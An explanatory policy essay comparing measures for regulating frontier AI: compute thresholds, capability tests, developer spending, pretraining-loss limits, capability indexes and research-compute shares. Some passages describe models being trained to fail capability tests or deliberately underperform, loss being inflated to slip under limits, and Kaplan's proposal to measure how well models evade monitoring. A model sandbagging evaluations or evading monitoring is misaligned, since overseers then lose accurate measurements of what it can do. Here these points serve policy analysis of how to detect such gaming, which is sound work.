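Universal standards would bring back the problem that compute thresholds were meant to solve, because many small companies could not afford independent testing at every stage. But a simple duty, such as reporting a break-in, would cost them almost nothing in a normal year. The recommendations are not yet law, and the legislature would have to decide how much of each duty applies to whom.

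### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

The same disagreement reached national politics at the end of November 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for federal legislation on AI safety, citing the dangers of biological attacks, widespread job losses and a loss of effective human control. The argument that followed was over a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws.

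McCandlish's statement gives the most direct reason for the lower threshold of 10^25. A federal law that copied 10^26 from the states would miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the best. The lower threshold would probably cover them.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold on November 30. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would also apply to much less capable ones. He argued that large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small firms and independent developers, so the rules would help companies like Anthropic against their competitors.

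The factor of a hundred may be right for the largest models, but it does not describe most of Anthropic's. By McCandlish's account, given four days later, many leading Claude models are within a factor of ten of 10^25. The models Sacks wants to leave out therefore overlap with those the law's supporters want to include, so no compute threshold could separate the two groups completely.

Sacks's argument about fixed costs is stronger. If meeting the law's requirements cost $2 million per model, it would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 10% to the cost of a $20 million one.

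A run at the proposed threshold costs roughly $20 million. At 40% of peak speed, 10^25 operations take about 7 million hours on an H100, or $14 million to $21 million at a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. That excludes staff, data and failed experiments. A company that can pay for all this might be small compared with Anthropic, but a hobbyist could not afford it. Cheaper chips will weaken this defense of the threshold each year, and by 2028 many more firms may be able to afford the same run.

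Independent developers face a greater risk from how a law counts modified models. Many of them start with a large model whose weights someone else has published, then train it a little further. If a federal law attributed all the original training operations to whoever last modified the model, someone who had spent a few hundred dollars could be responsible for a model above 10^25 operations. California avoids this by counting a developer's own compute, and a federal law could do the same.

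The charge that the threshold would favor Anthropic is only partly convincing. The company could afford the paperwork, but a lower threshold would also subject its smaller models to rules that do not currently cover them. Rivals that already publish safety tests for every major release would have little new to do, so the extra burden would fall mainly on companies that do not publish such tests.

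Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, about twice as many models will be above 10^25 as above 10^26, which gives a rough idea of how many more models a federal regulator would have to handle at the lower threshold. If the law required only a published report and notice of serious incidents, doubling the number would be a modest burden in return for covering the Claude models that 10^26 misses. If it required a government test before each release, the regulator would need about twice as many testers, or the companies would have to wait longer.

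## Choosing measures to use beside or instead of compute

Governments have always considered more than mass when regulating nuclear material. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, sorts material into three categories by how strictly states must guard it. Ten kilograms of uranium-235 falls into Category I, the strictest, if the uranium is enriched to 20% or more. The same amount falls into Category II if the enrichment is between 10% and 20%, and into Category III if it is below 10%.

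Fuel irradiated in a reactor can also drop by one category while it gives off more than one gray of radiation per hour at a distance of one meter. An unshielded thief at that distance would probably absorb a fatal dose in about five hours. The radiation fades over the years, so the fuel may later need stricter protection again.

The treaty makes little distinction between plutonium with different mixes of isotopes. Plutonium from power reactors contains a lot of plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons make a weapon harder to design. The treaty still treats it like weapons-grade plutonium because a skilled designer could use either. The only exception is for plutonium-238 heat-source material, which the IAEA also exempts.

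Inspectors can measure all these properties in the material itself. The candidates for a second measure in AI are less convenient. Useful points of comparison are whether each measure is known before training ends, whether an outsider can check it, how closely it tracks danger, and how easily a developer can game it.

### Capability tests

Tests of what a model can do indicate how dangerous it is better than training compute does. Koessler and colleagues describe a way to decide which test results should matter. A regulator first sets an acceptable level of risk. Researchers then map the steps by which a model could contribute to a particular harm and work out how capable it would have to be for the risk to exceed that level. That capability becomes the threshold. The threshold is only as reliable as the researchers' account of those steps, but the method gives a reason for setting it where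 it is.

Testers can examine a partly trained model, but the result that counts comes after training. An outsider can repeat the tests if the developer provides access. The developer can lower a score by training the model to fail or by giving it poor tools, so testers have to work hard to draw out the model's best performance.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 on which random guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, and companies then stopped reporting the score. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A law with a threshold of 85% would now cover many ordinary models, and no score on this exam could distinguish the most capable ones.

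Harder tests postpone the problem, but METR's evaluators are finding it difficult to keep up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A regulator could try to limit risk directly instead of limiting capabilities. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, consider this the ideal in the long run, with independent assessors and a rule such as less than 1% existential risk per month. A 1% risk every month would add up to about 11% over a year. They admit that such assessments are subjective and would take time to prepare, which makes them vulnerable to incompetent or malicious governments.

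### The developer's size or spending

A law can also select companies instead of models. California's SB 53 does this in part by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is known before training starts, auditors already check it, and few companies would turn away customers to stay below that threshold.

But revenue measures sales, so a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no product would have no revenue, however advanced its research, and would face only the lighter duties. The revenue test also does not close the gap that Anthropic's disclosure exposed, because SB 53 applies the test only to companies that have already crossed 10^26 operations.

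In the 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules should target the large companies that develop the most powerful models, much as banking law supervises banks and not only individual loans. Many of the risks depend on how a company works, including how it protects its model weights and what it does with models it never releases. A spending test fits this approach better than a revenue test.

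A law covering every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development would include the laboratory with no product and a company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations. Unless the law specified the kind of AI it meant, it would also include some companies that should probably be left out, such as a carmaker with a large self-driving program. It would miss a small firm that distilled a dangerous model from a larger one. Because chips get cheaper, a company spending just under $1 billion could do more each year, so the figure would need revising too.

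Spending is a poor guide to any particular model, so it works better for duties that apply to a whole company, such as security and incident reporting, than for deciding which model to test. Ziosi and colleagues list which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

### Pachocki's proposal to limit pretraining loss

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to "pace the frontier", meaning to deliberately slow the development of the most advanced AI. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as the quantity to measure for this purpose.

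Pachocki argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, shows how much intelligence there is to harness. Better algorithms and data lower the loss just as more compute does, so a limit on loss would not go out of date as methods improve.

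According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki put the loss of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

The proposal was for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki named four difficulties: loss figures from different laboratories are hard to compare, loss is only distantly related to the tests that guide safety decisions, it doesn't capture progress made after pretraining, and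 nobody knows how low it can go.

The second of these makes it hardest to choose a number. A loss of 0.91 is a perplexity of 2.5, and a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an informed guess. Waiting for a better forecast also has drawbacks, and Larsen and colleagues are not troubled by the difficulty because they think there is already good reason to slow down.

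### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. It runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the release. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool because it lets developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

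First, loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
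| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability, but that a model with a high loss may still exceed that level.

These examples come from the years when OpenAI's pretraining had almost stopped improving. METR found that loss has fallen much faster in 2026, so loss may now be a better guide. For instance, Anthropic's internal model from November had a much lower loss and a clearly higher index score than its released models.

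Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can easily make the loss look worse. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave Z zero probability, its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but a subtler trick might be enough. If a developer trained a model to give one token in 50 a tenth of the probability it would otherwise assign, and left its other predictions alone, the average loss would rise by 0.046 (the natural logarithm of 10, divided by 50), which is more than the gap between o3 and GPT-4.5.

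Auditors could read the training code and data, and could briefly train the model further to see whether its loss drops back. Some cases would still be hard to judge, because a developer might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text instead of continuing it. Either choice could raise the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. So the limit might make models less safe even if it slowed their development.

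Another problem, which Lorica (2026) raises in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of methods that companies have discovered but not yet used. If someone leaked the methods or a company abandoned the limit, progress could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Larsen and colleagues also think that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could build better systems despite the limit.

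They support the limit anyway. They argue that a delay is worth having even if some of it is lost later, and that a first standard could be amended. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

Pachocki never proposed using loss alone, and Kaplan would keep tracking it, so their positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would add three measures: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. They still disagree about whether loss should be the main limit or one of several measures. Based on the evidence from GPT-4.5 and o3, it should not be the main limit.

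### Why a loss limit needs a common test

The heights of the two companies' curves are not comparable, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, while Anthropic used its own data and units. If Anthropic's curve is lower at some date, the reason may be that its test text was easier to predict, not that its model was better.

Even on the same text, a model's average loss depends on how it divides the text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the penalties for each model's predictions add up to 200. The average loss is 0.8 for the model that divides the passage into 250 tokens and 1.0 for the one that divides it into 200 longer tokens. A law that banned models with an average loss below 0.9 would ban the first and allow the second.

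This matters a great deal for a law, which has to apply the same number to everyone, but hardly at all to a company watching its own progress, because its curve still shows when improvement speeds up. To remove the first problem, a regulator would need to use one collection of text for all developers and keep it secret so that nobody could train on it. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the second.

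Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce such a collection fairly easily, but someone would still have to choose what went into it. If it were mostly computer code, the limit would mainly catch models that are good at programming, and a company whose model was better at biology might stay under it.

A simpler rule would forbid each company from going below its own current loss. This would need no common test, but it would limit companies that are behind to weaker models than their rivals already have, so they would have little reason to agree.

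### Composite capability indexes

An index built from many tests keeps working when one of them wears out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain the method behind the Epoch index. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that the expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. If s is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model 2 units better scores 88%, one 4 units better 98%, and one 6 units better 99.8%. The benchmark separates the first two models clearly and the last two hardly at all, so harder benchmarks have to take over. (For multiple-choice tests, the curve starts at the score for guessing instead of zero.)

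A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. Ho, Denain and colleagues used about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

Unlike loss, an index reflects gains from reinforcement learning. It can also show changes in the pace of progress. In simulations, the method reliably detected a doubling of that pace within two or three months. In real data, Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years.

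An index is less precise as a legal threshold than it looks. Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. If ten times the compute adds about 15 points, as estimated, that range is equivalent to a nearly threefold difference in training compute. By comparison, the European Commission allows an error of only 30% in counting operations.

An index can also hide the ability a regulator cares about, because a model that is mediocre at most things but excellent at designing pathogens would have an unremarkable score. The regulator would also have to specify which index it meant. Anthropic's version began as a copy of Epoch AI's, but most of its benchmarks are internal and few overlap with the public ones. The two sets of scores are therefore not directly comparable, according to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*.

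Developers can train a model to score well on known benchmarks, but a developer facing a limit would want it to score poorly. Deliberately underperforming on a few tests would barely lower an index that combines many, so gaming an index takes more effort than gaming one test. Lifland and colleagues would include private benchmarks to make gaming the index even harder.

### Limits on compute for research

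The remaining proposal would limit how companies divide their compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest, for example, that at least 70% should go to running models for outside customers and 25% to safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, a company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. It would then gain little from hiding capability research there, because its competitors could read it.

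Dean and Larsen would instead limit the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and much of the freed compute goes to customers.

Limiting capabilities research requires a definition of it. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that still works when companies relabel their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but the limit would then also restrict safety research and serving customers. They recommend counting too much rather than too little, and not worrying about activities that use very little compute.

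A company sets its compute budget in advance, so regulators could know the planned shares before a training run begins. Checking them afterwards depends on logs and auditors inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already includes figures for how the company divides its compute, and Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside. Dean and Larsen worry most about research run on someone else's compute and about misclassified projects, because both can happen without anyone lying.

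The larger weakness is that a limit on research's share of compute does not cap the amount. If a company cuts research from 60% of its compute to 20% while its total triples, it uses as much compute for research as before. For a company with a million H100s, even 5% would be enough to train about six models at the American threshold in a year. A limit on shares therefore slows a company compared with what it could have done, but does not prevent it from training any particular model.

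Two other proposals target the same feedback between AI and AI research. Lifland and colleagues would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model's training ends before using it for AI research. Dario Amodei has suggested a similar delay, of days, for internal models that could advance the frontier. A delay is easy to set and understand, but an auditor would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

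Kaplan also wants to measure how much AI speeds up that research, which is harder for outsiders to do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with legal powers could see everything, but the public would still have to trust the regulator's account.

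### Which measures work together

| Measure | Known before training ends? | Can an outsider check it? | How closely does it follow danger? | How easily can a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the plan | With the developer's records | Loosely, and the link shifts each year | Hard with fixed methods; easier through distillation |
| Capability tests | Only provisionally | Yes, with access to the model | Closely, for the abilities tested | Fairly easy unless testers push for the model's best |
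| Revenue or spending | Yes | Yes, through audited accounts | Indirectly | Hard for a large company |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, by forecast and during the run | With the pretrained model and a common test text | Well for pretraining; misses later stages | Easy unless auditors examine the training |
| Capability index | Only provisionally | Yes, with access to the model | Well for general ability; poorly for one dangerous skill | Harder than a single test |
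| Share of compute for research | Yes, from the budget | With logs and an auditor inside | Follows the speed of progress, not the danger of a model | By relabeling work or using outside compute |

Heim and Koessler recommend a two-stage filter in which models that reach a compute threshold must undergo capability tests. This still misses capable models below the threshold, because nobody is obliged to test them.

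Combining a spending threshold with capability tests closes much of that gap. A company that spends enough would have to test its leading models, including those it does not release, regardless of their training compute. This combination would have covered all of Anthropic's best models in 2026. It would do little about a small firm with a distilled model, so a law might keep a compute threshold as a second trigger for coverage.

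A regulator could use loss and a capability index together to correct the main errors of each. For example, it could examine every model with a loss below 0.89 or an index score above 140. Of the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, GPT-4.5 would qualify by its loss, o1 and o3 would qualify by their scores, and GPT-4o would not qualify. The regulator would also get a warning from the loss during pretraining, months before anyone could calculate a final score.

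Auditors can detect tricks by comparing loss with compute. A developer's earlier models show roughly what loss a given amount of compute should produce. If a new run uses five times as much compute but its loss is no better, an auditor has reason to look for sabotaged predictions. If the loss is much lower than expected, the developer has either found better methods or left some compute out of its count.

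A limit on research compute needs to be paired with an index that shows whether the limit is working, as Lifland and colleagues propose. If a company reports that research has fallen from 60% of its compute to 20%, but its scores on the index keep rising as fast as before, then its total compute has grown, its methods have improved or its report is wrong. The regulator could tighten the limit in the first two cases, but would need the auditor's logs to tell whether the report is wrong.
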